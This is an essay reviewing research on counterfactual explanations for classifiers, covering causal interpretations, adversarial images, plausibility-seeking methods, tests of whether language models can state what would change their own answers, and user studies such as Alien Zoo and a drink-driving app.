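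Causal models still require judgement, because somebody has to decide which variables to include and what they stand for. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore want designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, which facts they hold fixed and why. The request seems sensible, although a designer could meet it and still choose badly. This doesn't mean that every choice about how to measure similarity is a moral one. For example, dividing a change in exam score by the typical deviation is mostly a way to handle differences in units.

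Wachter and colleagues' explanations can avoid the argument about what race is if the bank or school words them more carefully. Anybody with access to the network can change the number for race from 1 to 0, keep the other two numbers and read off the new prediction. That prediction is a fact about the network and requires no theory of race. The school should therefore tell the student what the network would have predicted if the record had listed the student as white, rather than describe a white version of the student.

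A change of race in an explanation is also useful evidence, and Wachter and colleagues concluded from it that the person's treatment depends on race. With the distance functions they used, changing race makes a point further away, so race should change in the nearest point only if this helps to reach the target. However, the search may not have found the nearest point, and Ignatiev and colleagues found that such searches often make unnecessary changes. It would be easy to check whether the change of race was necessary by restoring the original race and running the network again.

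An explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores race. The fifth student was white, and that student's explanation changed only the exam score, although the same network used race. White students could read their explanations without learning that the network treated black students differently. Wachter and colleagues also warned that dependence on race doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination, and that large statistical studies are better than explanations of single decisions at finding systematic bias.

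### Causes inside a classifier

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, argues that if these explanations describe the classifier, they give the causes of its decision. He uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition, which says roughly that one variable is a direct cause of another if some intervention on the first would change the second while every other variable in the model stayed fixed. The applicant's salary and balance both meet this condition, since a large enough change to either would reverse the decision. Baron is discussing interventions on the classifier's inputs, so it doesn't matter that a raise would also increase the applicant's savings.

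When an explanation changes several features at once, Baron treats them as a single variable with several parts. Every correct counterfactual explanation therefore identifies at least one cause, but it may miss others. Alice's bank, for example, could mention home ownership and leave out her sex. Baron also imagines a bank that designs its distance function so that changes of race are always further away than other changes that would reverse the decision. Every explanation given to an applicant called Alex is then true and describes the nearest alternative, but none mentions race.

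Woodward's definition doesn't use nearness, since any change that reverses the decision is enough. This exposes the bank's trick, but a complete list of causes might not be very informative. If a classifier adds up its features, even a feature with a tiny weight is a cause if it can take extreme enough values. Alex would also need to know how much each feature had to change, so some measure of size is still useful.

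Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, objects to talking about causes here. A trained classifier is in effect a mathematical function, and many computers can run the same one. The electrical events in a computer cause one another, but the number 25 doesn't cause a function to have a certain value, just as 2 and 3 don't cause their sum to be 5. Buijsman agrees that the output depends on the input and that we can ask what a different input would have produced. He draws on an account of counterfactuals in mathematics that Baron co-wrote.

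This reading doesn't settle the direction of explanation. The applicant's balance should explain the bank's decision, and not the other way round, but a distance function also lets one infer from a different decision what the balance would have been. Without causes to supply the direction, Buijsman takes it from the order of the instructions, because any computer that runs the program has to read the input before it calculates the output. This works, but the direction then comes from the physical computers that he had set aside.

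The dispute makes little difference to most applicants, since both philosophers accept that a balance of 30 would have led to approval. It matters if the computer malfunctions, because a faulty computer can give a different output for the same input, while the function can't. An applicant who suspects a fault needs to know what caused the output on that occasion. Baron's reading therefore seems more useful for contesting a particular decision, while Buijsman's suits questions about the bank's rule.

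### One point or an equation

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, accept the causal reading but think that a single alternative input is a poor explanation. Their example is a loan applicant, also called Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and would have got his loan if he had earned $35,000. Knowing this doesn't tell him whether the classifier ignores salary until it reaches exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. They point out that physicists would not be satisfied with a list of such cases and would look for the equation behind them.

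They therefore want an explanation to include an equation that is at least roughly correct for people like Mr Jones. Their program CLEAR fits this equation to the classifier's outputs for many artificial variations on a person's data, then checks it against actual counterfactuals. In one case, a network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the record to "married" raised this to 0.57. CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61, and the program reported the error of 0.04.

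This approach returns to the local approximations that Wachter and colleagues wanted to avoid, though reporting the errors partly answers their objection. An accurate equation may also be too complicated for a bank's customers. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest varying the amount of detail for different people, so that a customer might learn only which features mattered most. Mr Jones might then no longer know that $35,000 was enough.

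The bank's full equation is short enough to print in a letter to the applicant whose salary is 75. But the equation would not show that a raise of 10 is enough, because that also depends on how much of the raise the applicant saves.

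## Altered images, edited sentences and small changes that are not real alternatives

The bank's equation has only two features, while an image classifier can have more than a hundred thousand. The nearest image with a different label often looks exactly like the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such an image for every sample they tried. In one demonstration, the classifier AlexNet labelled a set of photographs correctly but labelled a slightly altered version of each one "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital photograph.

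Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, because someone could use it to attack a system. Random changes are much less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added heavy random noise to handwritten digits, people could hardly read them, but a classifier still got 51% right. Calculated changes about a sixteenth of that size left the digits readable, and the classifier they were designed for got none right. Some of the altered digits also fooled classifiers that had learned from different examples. Years of work on defences have not removed the weakness, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests. (Convolutional networks are a common type of image classifier.)

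### A counterfactual by another name

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would give it a chosen label while keeping every pixel within its normal range. They couldn't solve this exactly, so they minimised a sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for missing the target. Wachter and colleagues' formula for the refused loan has the same two parts. *DeepFool* (2015) presents a method that changes an image's label from "whale" to "turtle". It also defines an adversarial change as the smallest one that alters the label. Wachter and colleagues cited this definition and called it "a counterfactual by a different name".

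They did note that the usual attacks make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas their own distance function favours changing a few features. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images. They warned that a solution must come from a "possible world", and that this is at least as important as being close. They thought counterfactuals could not reliably explain decisions about images until researchers found a way to describe the range of real ones.

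"Possible" means something narrower here than it does for Lewis, because an input must also be plausible, meaning that it fits the real data well. An altered photograph exists as soon as somebody saves the file, but it isn't plausible. By Lewis's rule, it is true that AlexNet would have answered "ostrich" if the pixels had had those values. But a viewer learns almost nothing from this conditional except that the classifier responds to something people can't see.

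### Two more pets

Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. He imagines someone who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than they really do. This is an adversarial example because the bank's program now gives the wrong answer. A classifier that never made mistakes would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals. For instance, the image nearest to a given 3 that it labels as a 9 would be a counterfactual, and would really show a 9.

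Adversarial examples and counterfactuals also differ in how near the input has to be. An attacker only needs an input that is near enough, and one a little further away often works better against other classifiers. A counterfactual must be at least as near as every other input that gets a different answer, or it may include a change that had no effect on the answer. If an applicant needs only a higher salary to be approved, but the bank describes an approved applicant who also has a different gender, gender will look like a reason for the refusal.

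These definitions overlap. The nearest image that AlexNet labels "ostrich" is an adversarial example because it is misclassified, and a counterfactual because it is the nearest. Freiesleben's definition of a counterfactual *explanation* also requires that a person be able to understand it, which might exclude this image.

Misclassification can also be hard to define. People can usually agree on what a photograph shows, but the right answer to a loan application presumably depends on whether the applicant would repay, and nobody can check this for an applicant who doesn't exist. Freiesleben acknowledges that he has no formal definition. He suggests that one might start from causes, so that an attack would change the answer by changing something causally irrelevant, such as the applicant's number of pets.

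Freiesleben doubts that a better distance function would exclude the altered images classified as ostriches. They look almost identical to the originals, so any measure that matched human judgement would also have to place them nearby. He thinks the problem lies partly in the classifier, which hasn't learned the robust concepts that people use to tell objects apart. This seems right, so a method that rejects implausible inputs can hide a real weakness in the classifier, even though its explanations are easier to read.

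### Staying near real data

The simplest way to get a plausible alternative is to pick a real one, such as the most similar past applicant whom the bank approved. But if the bank has never approved anyone much like the current applicant, even the closest match may be very different.

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, also use real cases, but they want a series of other real cases to lead to the one they choose. They compare four points on a graph, all of which get the desired answer. A is the nearest, but there are hardly any real cases around it. B is further past the decision boundary and just as isolated. C and D both have many real cases around them. C is nearer than D, but they prefer D because the data form an unbroken path to it. Their example is mortgage applicants with few skills who are told to double their salary, which they may struggle to do without training first.

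Their method links each case in the data to others close to it. The user can delete links that a person couldn't follow, such as those between people of different sexes. Each remaining link has a weight, which is its length multiplied by a number that rises as the surrounding data become sparser. In their experiments, this number was minus the logarithm of the density. A standard route-finding algorithm then looks for the path with the lowest total weight that leads to a case with the desired answer. Suppose one path has a length of 3 and runs through an area with a density of 0.05, while another has a length of 5 and a density of 0.5. The first has a weight of 3 × 3.00 = 9.0 and the second has a weight of 5 × 0.69 = 3.5, so the method chooses the longer path.

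In a test on handwritten digits, the path from a 0 to an 8 passed through a series of other zeros that gradually changed shape. This works well for digits but is less convincing when the cases are people. Each case on the path is a different person at one moment, so a chain of customers between a low salary and a high one doesn't show that anybody has moved along it. The method also favours common cases over similar ones, much like the students who imagined Mr Jones taking his usual route.

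Other methods create new inputs with a generative model, a program that has learned to produce realistic examples. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes one called Revise, whose generative model turns a short list of numbers into an image. Revise finds the list that best represents the original image, then adjusts the numbers in small steps until the resulting image gets the new label. The result should look realistic, but it may not look much like the original, because a small adjustment to the list can alter the whole image. The search can also fail, as it did for 22% of the handwritten digits in an earlier test.

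Even a realistic image can be adversarial. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested three methods that use a generative model to keep images realistic. They trained a second classifier to imitate the original classifier and checked whether images that changed the original's output also changed the second's. If they didn't, the researchers counted them as adversarial. When the task was to detect whether a celebrity was smiling, 98%, 91% and 78% of the three methods' images passed this test. When they added a copyright tag to the photographs so that it correlated with smiling, the rates fell to 56%, 12% and 15%.

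Their own method searches using a smoothed imitation of the classifier, and all its images passed the test with the copyright tag. However, the test also uses an imitation, so it probably favours their method. The method failed to change the answer for nearly half of a set of tissue images, while one competing method changed it for 93%. An image that changes only the original classifier's answer still shows something true about that classifier, which an engineer looking for faults would want to know.

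Bender and colleagues openly give up some closeness to the original image. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", they would rather change the mouth clearly than slightly alter scattered, unrelated pixels, even if that would be the smaller change.

### Rotor blades for a helicopter

Delaney and colleagues compared these methods with what people do. They trained a classifier that got 98.9% of handwritten digits right and picked 50 of its mistakes. They gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing program and told them, for example, that the classifier had read a 5 as a 3. Half the students had to edit the image to help the classifier label it correctly, and the other half had to do so with the smallest possible changes. In a pilot study, five more students edited 30 doodles of things such as bicycles and pizzas. Four computer methods, including Revise and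 the method of Wachter and colleagues, corrected the same images.

People changed the digits significantly more than three of the four methods did. The fourth, Revise, made larger changes than people on one measure of distance and about equally large ones on another. Students who had to make the smallest possible changes edited less than other students, but still more than the methods that aim for small changes. To compare one human image with one from each method, Delaney and colleagues averaged the students' edits. Averaging can't have exaggerated the human changes, because an average image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average.

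They also measured how confident the classifier was in the correct label while randomly switching off parts of it. Its average confidence was 0.94 for the digits people had edited, and between 0.33 and 0.66 for those from the four methods. For the doodles, it was 0.71 for people's edits and between 0.16 and 0.34 for the methods. Other measures of how well the images fitted the real data gave less clear results, and Revise did better than people on some of them.

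Delaney and colleagues conclude that people make larger, meaningful changes that bring an image closer to a typical member of the right class, rather than "minimally edit" it. The task may have encouraged this. To a student, the misread 5 was already a 5, so the natural way to help was to make it clearer. The students also couldn't know exactly where the decision boundary was, which gave them good reason to go well past it. By contrast, an applicant who asks what would have got them a loan wants a different answer rather than a correction.

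The conclusion also depends on measuring changes in pixels. When the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, which changed many pixels but only one part of the helicopter. The computer methods changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see. If one counts parts instead of pixels, the human edit may well be the nearest alternative. The experiment gives good evidence that people don't measure nearness in pixels, but it doesn't show that they ignore nearness.

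### Asking a language model about itself

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can answer a question and then describe what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, imagine a doctor who asks a model about a 60-year-old man. It predicts a high risk of heart disease and adds that it would have predicted a low risk if his blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. The doctor can test this by giving the model the altered description in a new conversation.

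Checking whether the model has named the smallest change also requires knowing where its answers change. Mayne and colleagues (including Russell from the 2017 paper and Delaney from the image study) therefore used three tasks with only two to four features each. The models had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases, so the researchers could ask a model about all of them and find the nearest case with a different answer.

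The seven models tested were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. When asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the models usually gave one that worked, with an average success rate of 97% on the income task. But across all three tasks, they named a nearest case only 2.9% of the time. When o3 had to make a house expensive, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

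When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models often made changes too small to alter the outcome, and the success rate on the income task fell to 36%. The models gave a nearest case 14.9% of the time, and none did so more than 32% of the time on any task. The table gives the results for o3, where "overshoot" is how much further its successful changes went than necessary, as a share of the greatest possible distance between two cases.

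| Task | Overshoot when asked for any change | Nearest case found | Overshoot when asked for the smallest change | Nearest case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 4.3% | 2% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 42% | 0% | 1% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 0% | 2% | 17.5% |

The small overshoots in the fourth column are less impressive than they look, because the column leaves out the changes that failed, and only about 40% of o3's changes worked.

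Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Some models were poor at comparing distances, but o3 always picked the nearest of four houses in a separate test. The models' answers were also stable enough to predict. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91% of its failed changes failed with every wording. The most revealing evidence came from 30 examples of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which calculated distances correctly but treated the judge of the house as some other program and did not try to predict the model's own answer. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

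The nearest case existed each time, and an ordinary program could find it by querying the model on every possibility. A company that uses a language model to make decisions could likewise test many alternatives instead of asking the model to explain itself, though this becomes impractical with many features. The seven models are no longer among the strongest, so newer ones may do better.

### Jelly beans and film reviews

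Even finding a change that works can be hard in free text. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six sets of questions. In one question, somebody puts jelly beans in a box until it weighs 2 pounds, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. A version of Llama correctly answered 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the right answer 22, and it answered 26 when given the revised problem afresh. Changing the 2 to 3.5 would have made the right answer 25.

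On mathematical problems like this one, most models' revisions led to the target answer less than 10% of the time. The success rate rose considerably when the earlier conversation, including the target, remained in the model's context. A model's answer therefore depends partly on the earlier conversation, so an explanation should specify whether that conversation stays the same.

Larger models seem to be better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on pairs of sentences whose relation the models had to judge. Each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. The larger models also made more of their edits in the passages that people had marked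 as important. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but the two findings are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues didn't test whether any edit was the smallest possible.

When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the important words first and then change them, the edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked, but fewer of them worked. Judging the explanations by how sensible they looked would have favored the less accurate ones. Repeated attempts may help more. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model revises its edit several times using feedback, for example about which words matter most. This method balances making edits that work with keeping them small better than three earlier methods did.

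### The distance between two sentences

Kalyvas and colleagues used two measures of how close two texts are. One is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The other uses a program to represent the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and compares the lists.

Different measures of the distance between two texts can disagree badly. "I would not watch this film again" and "I would watch this film again" differ by one word but give opposite verdicts. "Once was more than enough" shares no words with the first sentence but makes nearly the same point. The choice of measure also affects how far a model seems to overshoot. When Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for any change that would reverse its answer about a house, it overshot by 14% of the greatest possible distance when they compared the houses' features, and by 58%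 when they compared the meanings of the descriptions.

Neither measure is quite right for a film review. Edit distance treats "not" like any other word. Similarity of meaning works against the purpose of the edit, which is to turn a negative review into a positive one. The edited review should discuss the same film and mention the same actors and scenes but reach the opposite verdict, so somebody has to decide which parts of the meaning stay fixed and which change. Nobody can check every sentence that could be written, so a claim to have found the nearest one is also much harder to test than it was for the 1,600 houses.

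The right measure also depends on whether the question is about the classifier or the reviewer. A classifier's output depends on the words in the review, so if deleting "not" changes the output, that is a good explanation of it. But if the reviewer had enjoyed the film, they would probably have written a different review from the first sentence on.

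## Alien Zoo, a drink-driving app and whether these explanations help people

Researchers have published several hundred programs that generate counterfactual explanations, often claiming that people will find the results helpful, but they seldom test whether people do. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on the subject. Only 21% of the papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested a specific property of the proposed method.

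Two such properties are closeness and plausibility, meaning fit with the real data. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared them in an online game called Alien Zoo.

### Feeding the shubs

The player looks after a pack of ten aliens, called shubs, and has to work out what to feed them. There are five plants, and a meal can contain up to six leaves of each. A good meal makes the pack grow and a bad one makes it shrink. The game lasts 12 rounds. After every second round, the player sees their last two meals, what happened to the pack, and what they could have fed the shubs for a better result.

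Players don't know that only three of the plants matter. More leaves of plant 2 make the pack grow faster, but only if the meal also includes one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. A decision tree trained on 10,922 sample meals calculated the growth.

Kuhl and colleagues showed one group of players the meal closest to their own that would have given the better result. The other group's suggestions had to come from the 10,922 sample meals, which is how the researchers defined "plausible". Both groups saw the suggestions in the same form.

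The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each received $4, and the ten best players got another $2. The researchers then removed 26 people who had rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers, which left 40 players in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

The closest suggestions helped players more than the plausible ones, contrary to the researchers' expectation. By the last two rounds, players given the closest suggestions had significantly larger packs, although the difference over the whole game was not significant.

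No other measure favoured either group. The two groups chose equally fast and rated the feedback almost equally helpful. When asked which plants mattered, the closest group got an average of 2.9 out of 5 right and the plausible group 3.2, where guessing would give 2.5, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

Pack size is an awkward measure of learning because changes compound from round to round. Meals that always produce 10% growth turn ten aliens into about 31 after 12 rounds, while 20% growth produces about 89. A modest early advantage can therefore look large by the end. Players in both groups could also copy a suggested meal without understanding why it worked, though a suggestion that differs from the last meal by only a leaf or two may be easier to remember.

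Kuhl and colleagues offer several explanations. Players may have found the closer meals more believable, as people seem to find closer alternatives to their own memories. A near miss may have made them try harder, or larger differences may have been harder to take in. A close alternative may also work like a controlled experiment. Suppose a player feeds the shubs three leaves of plant 1, one of plant 2 and two of plant 4. A suggestion that only adds leaves of plant 2 clearly hints that plant 2 matters, whereas a sample meal might also change plants 1 and 3, which make no difference. But if this were the main reason, the closest group should have been better at naming the plants that mattered, and it wasn't.

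### What an invented zoo can show

Nobody starts the game with opinions about what shubs eat, so no player has an advantage from prior knowledge, but nobody can recognise a plausible meal either. A bank's customers, by contrast, know that people rarely double their salaries, and an explanation consistent with this may make more sense to them.

Plausibility also meant very little in this zoo. Kuhl and colleagues drew their sample from a set that contained every possible meal equally often, so a meal in the sample was no more typical than one outside it. A bank's past customers, by contrast, cluster around certain combinations of salary and savings. In the zoo, the "plausible" group simply received suggestions that were further away than necessary. The experiment is therefore quite a good test of nearness but a poor test of plausibility. The effect was small, though, and the researchers want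 larger studies to confirm it.

Advice is also easier to give in the zoo than for loans. As Kuhl and colleagues point out, players can make any change they like, and changing one plant never affects another. The result therefore applies best to a beginner who is exploring an unfamiliar system and can try again without penalty.

### Over the limit

Warren and colleagues used a more familiar subject. Their simulated app, SafeLimit, assessed whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used the person's weight and gender, how many units of alcohol they had drunk, how long they had been drinking, and whether their stomach was full or empty.

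The 127 participants went through 40 cases, guessing the app's verdict each time and then seeing the right answer. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback, and afterward filled in questionnaires on how satisfying they found the explanations and how much they trusted the app.

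| What people read | Correct answers, both stages | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation (41 people) | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation (43 people) | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only (43 people) | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's verdicts significantly better than the group that saw only the verdicts, but the gain was less than two extra correct answers in 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

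People were clearly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more. But people given counterfactuals were not significantly more satisfied or trusting than those given no explanation, so the low ratings for causal explanations are as notable as the high ones for counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal sentences added nothing new. Participants could already see that John had drunk 4 units, while the counterfactual gave them a second number.

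The kind of feature made more difference than the kind of explanation. Gender and stomach fullness are categorical features, with a few separate values each. Units, weight and drinking time are continuous, or nearly so. In the second stage, the researchers asked people to consider one particular feature in each case. People were more accurate with the categorical features, and they improved between the two stages only with those features.

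This happened whatever people had read, so it doesn't show that counterfactual explanations work better for categorical features. The number of values may matter more than the type. In the study, drinking time took 60 values and weight took 36, while a stomach could only be full or empty. Someone who hears that a full stomach mattered has only one alternative to consider, whereas drinking time has dozens. Similarly, nobody who read about Mr Jones's crash suggested that he could have arrived two seconds earlier.

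Warren and colleagues suggest that customers may understand advice to improve a credit score from "bad" to "good" more easily than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. That seems likely, but a customer who wants the loan still has to know that 4.6 is enough.

### Helpful to read, but no help in predicting

Ratings at the end of a long task may be a crude measure, so Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, asked people to rate each explanation as they read it. Their first experiment had 177 participants. Some used SafeLimit, and others used ChemSafe, an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Both apps used the same cases with the features renamed, so units of alcohol, for instance, became pH.

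Participants read 16 verdicts with either counterfactual or causal explanations and then predicted the verdicts for 16 new cases. They rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but these didn't make their predictions any more accurate. People did predict more accurately when the topic was familiar. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

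Celar and Byrne think that a counterfactual makes people imagine two situations from the start, what happened and what would have happened instead, while a causal explanation makes them imagine only one. This could explain why counterfactuals feel more informative. But most people who are told that Jarred was over the limit because he drank on an empty stomach can work out that a full one might have kept him under it, so the two kinds of explanation are almost equally useful for predicting the app's next verdict.

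People tend to overestimate how well they understand how everyday things work, and an explanation may make them more confident without improving their understanding. Warren and colleagues describe a study of a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. People who read explanations that contrasted one rule with another said they understood the app better than people who read none, but they were no better at predicting its advice.

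Other studies comparing counterfactual explanations with no explanation have had mixed results. In an experiment in *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), people who saw counterfactual images did not predict an image classifier's answers significantly better than a control group. Byrne concludes from the studies overall that, compared with no explanation, counterfactual explanations help people predict a system's decisions, but that causal explanations help just as much. The SafeLimit results fit this, though they suggest that the help is small.

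### Would you drive?

The gap between how helpful explanations feel and how much they help may depend on the task. In Celar and Byrne's second experiment, 173 people imagined that the details in each new case were their own and said whether they would be willing to drive, or to handle the chemical. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the app's verdict. This time, people who had read counterfactual explanations were more accurate than those who had read causal ones. They also tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

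Counterfactual explanations led to clearly better choices than causal ones in eight of the 16 cases and clearly worse ones in six. They helped when the right answer was "under the limit" or "safe", while causal explanations helped when it was "over the limit" or "unsafe". Celar and Byrne suggest that people pay most attention to an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. When Elliot is under the limit, the counterfactual explanation mentions being over it by describing how he would have been, and when Jarred is over the limit, the causal explanation mentions that he is.

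A refused loan is a bad outcome, but its counterfactual explanation mentions the good one, approval. If the pattern carried over to loans, an applicant might learn more from hearing that the bank refused because their balance was low than from the counterfactual. Nobody has tested this, however, and an applicant wants to know how to change the result, which the participants were not trying to do.

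In two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the researchers reversed all the app's verdicts and explanations, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. People no longer preferred counterfactual explanations, which again gave no advantage in accuracy. With alcohol, people's answers matched the reversed app only 42% and 43% of the time in the two experiments. They apparently trusted their own knowledge and expected the app to be right about the new cases. With chemicals, where they had no such knowledge, the figures were 52% and 53%, close to guessing. People therefore seem to dismiss a wrong explanation more easily when they know the subject, though that is usually when they least need an explanation.

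### Switching to the AI's choice

An explanation can also change what people choose. Byrne describes a series of experiments, which she and colleagues have submitted for publication, based on a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A. When the same options are worded in terms of deaths, 400 people die under program C, and program D has a one-third chance that nobody dies. Most people then choose the gamble, D.

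After people had made the usual choice, they learned that an AI system recommended the opposite, and only about a fifth to a quarter of them switched. When the recommendation came from a human expert, about half did. When the AI's recommendation came with a counterfactual explanation, for example that in previous cases the outcome would have been worse with program A, between a third and nearly half switched. A causal explanation, that in previous cases the outcome was good because people had chosen program B, did not seem to increase switching.

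Byrne suggests that counterfactuals help people consider possibilities they had overlooked. Someone who chooses program A because it saves 200 people may not have considered that 400 will die. But the counterfactual also compares the programs, while the causal explanation leaves out how A would have done. A fairer test would give both groups the results of both programs.

The experiments can't show that switching improved anyone's decision. On average, each program saves 200 people, so there is no correct answer. A and C are the same program in different words, as are B and D. The AI recommended the gamble to people who had chosen the certain option, and vice versa. Counterfactual explanations persuaded people to switch in both directions, so their success didn't depend on which program was better.

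Persuasion is useful when the advice is good and people would otherwise reject it, but harmful when the advice is bad. In the insulin study, people followed the app even when it was wrong, which Delaney and colleagues also note with concern. To find out whether counterfactuals persuade people for good reasons, researchers could use problems with a correct answer, have the AI recommend the wrong option half the time, and see whether people switch to its recommendation more often when it is right.

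### Lamps, mushrooms and personal priorities

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 asked people which explanations they like. In Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang's *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people looked at six puzzling scenes in automated homes and offices. They ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. In one scene, a meeting-room door was locked. The causal explanation was that it was before 8:30, and the counterfactual one was that the door would have been open if it had been later.

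Participants had no clear favourite between causal and counterfactual explanations. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, but also last more often. They rated the wording of causal explanations much higher, at 4.24 against 2.94, and the content of counterfactual ones slightly higher, at 3.65 against 3.53. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change something. The researchers recruited 17 people through personal contacts, so these patterns are only suggestive. The study also didn't test whether anyone understood the rules better afterwards.

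The program that wrote these explanations measures nearness by giving priority to changes within the user's control. It then favours explanations with few changes and few side effects, and changes that undo something recent or unusual, which are the kinds of change people tend to imagine for themselves. This doesn't guarantee useful advice. In the researchers' example, Alice walks into her living room in the evening, wants it dark, and finds that the lamp has come on. The program's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This is true, and Alice can leave, but it doesn't help her if, as is presumably the case, she wants to be in the room.

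Two larger studies looked at which qualities of an explanation go with high ratings. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed how 206 people rated explanations for overall satisfaction and for qualities such as feasibility, completeness and trust. More complex explanations didn't necessarily satisfy people less, which counts against the assumption that the shortest explanation is always best.

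In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of explanations with scores from the formulas researchers use. They had 167 people rate 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85, the ratings had almost no correlation with the distance between the original and the alternative, or with the number of features changed. Combining seven such measures didn't predict the ratings well either.

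The results for mushrooms alone were different, and Liedeker and colleagues concluded that people preferred fewer and smaller changes there. That conclusion depends on how they handled their rating scale, on which 1 was the best score and 4 the worst. They don't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations, and if they didn't, the same figures would mean that people preferred larger changes. The study could also reliably detect only strong relationships. All the explanations came from a single method that looks for nearby alternatives, so people may have seen few that were far away.

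Distance seems to matter more when people consider acting on an explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people were moderately more willing to carry out plans that required smaller changes. It then reports a similar test in which 14 AI models rated plans for getting a loan in place of people. All 14 tended to give higher ratings to plans that required smaller changes, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. This wide range is a reason not to treat any one model as a substitute for a real applicant.

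It also matters whose measure of distance is used. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which includes a two-day study with 43 people, a distance weighted by each person's own priorities correctly predicted about 84% of their preferred explanations, considerably more than ordinary distance did. This suggests that people care about nearness but measure it by how burdensome a change would be for them, rather than by how much other customers' balances vary. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that people generally find counterfactual explanations easier to act on than lists of the most important features, but that a counterfactual that doesn't suit the person's needs may be worse than a list.

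### Testing nearness instead of wording

The drink-driving studies can't show whether the nearest alternative is the best one to give, though they are often treated as evidence about counterfactual explanations in general. Warren and colleagues made each explanation by changing one feature in small steps until the verdict changed, so participants never saw a distant alternative. Celar and Byrne's explanations referred only to "more" or "fewer" units, with no figure, so they gave a direction but didn't identify a nearest alternative.

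A test of nearness has to vary the distance and keep the wording the same. Suppose John is over the limit after 6 units and would have been under it with 4 but not with 5. One group could read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 4 units, and another that he would have been under it if he had drunk 1. Both statements are true and differ only in the number of units. Both groups would then predict whether new people were over the limit, including some close to it.

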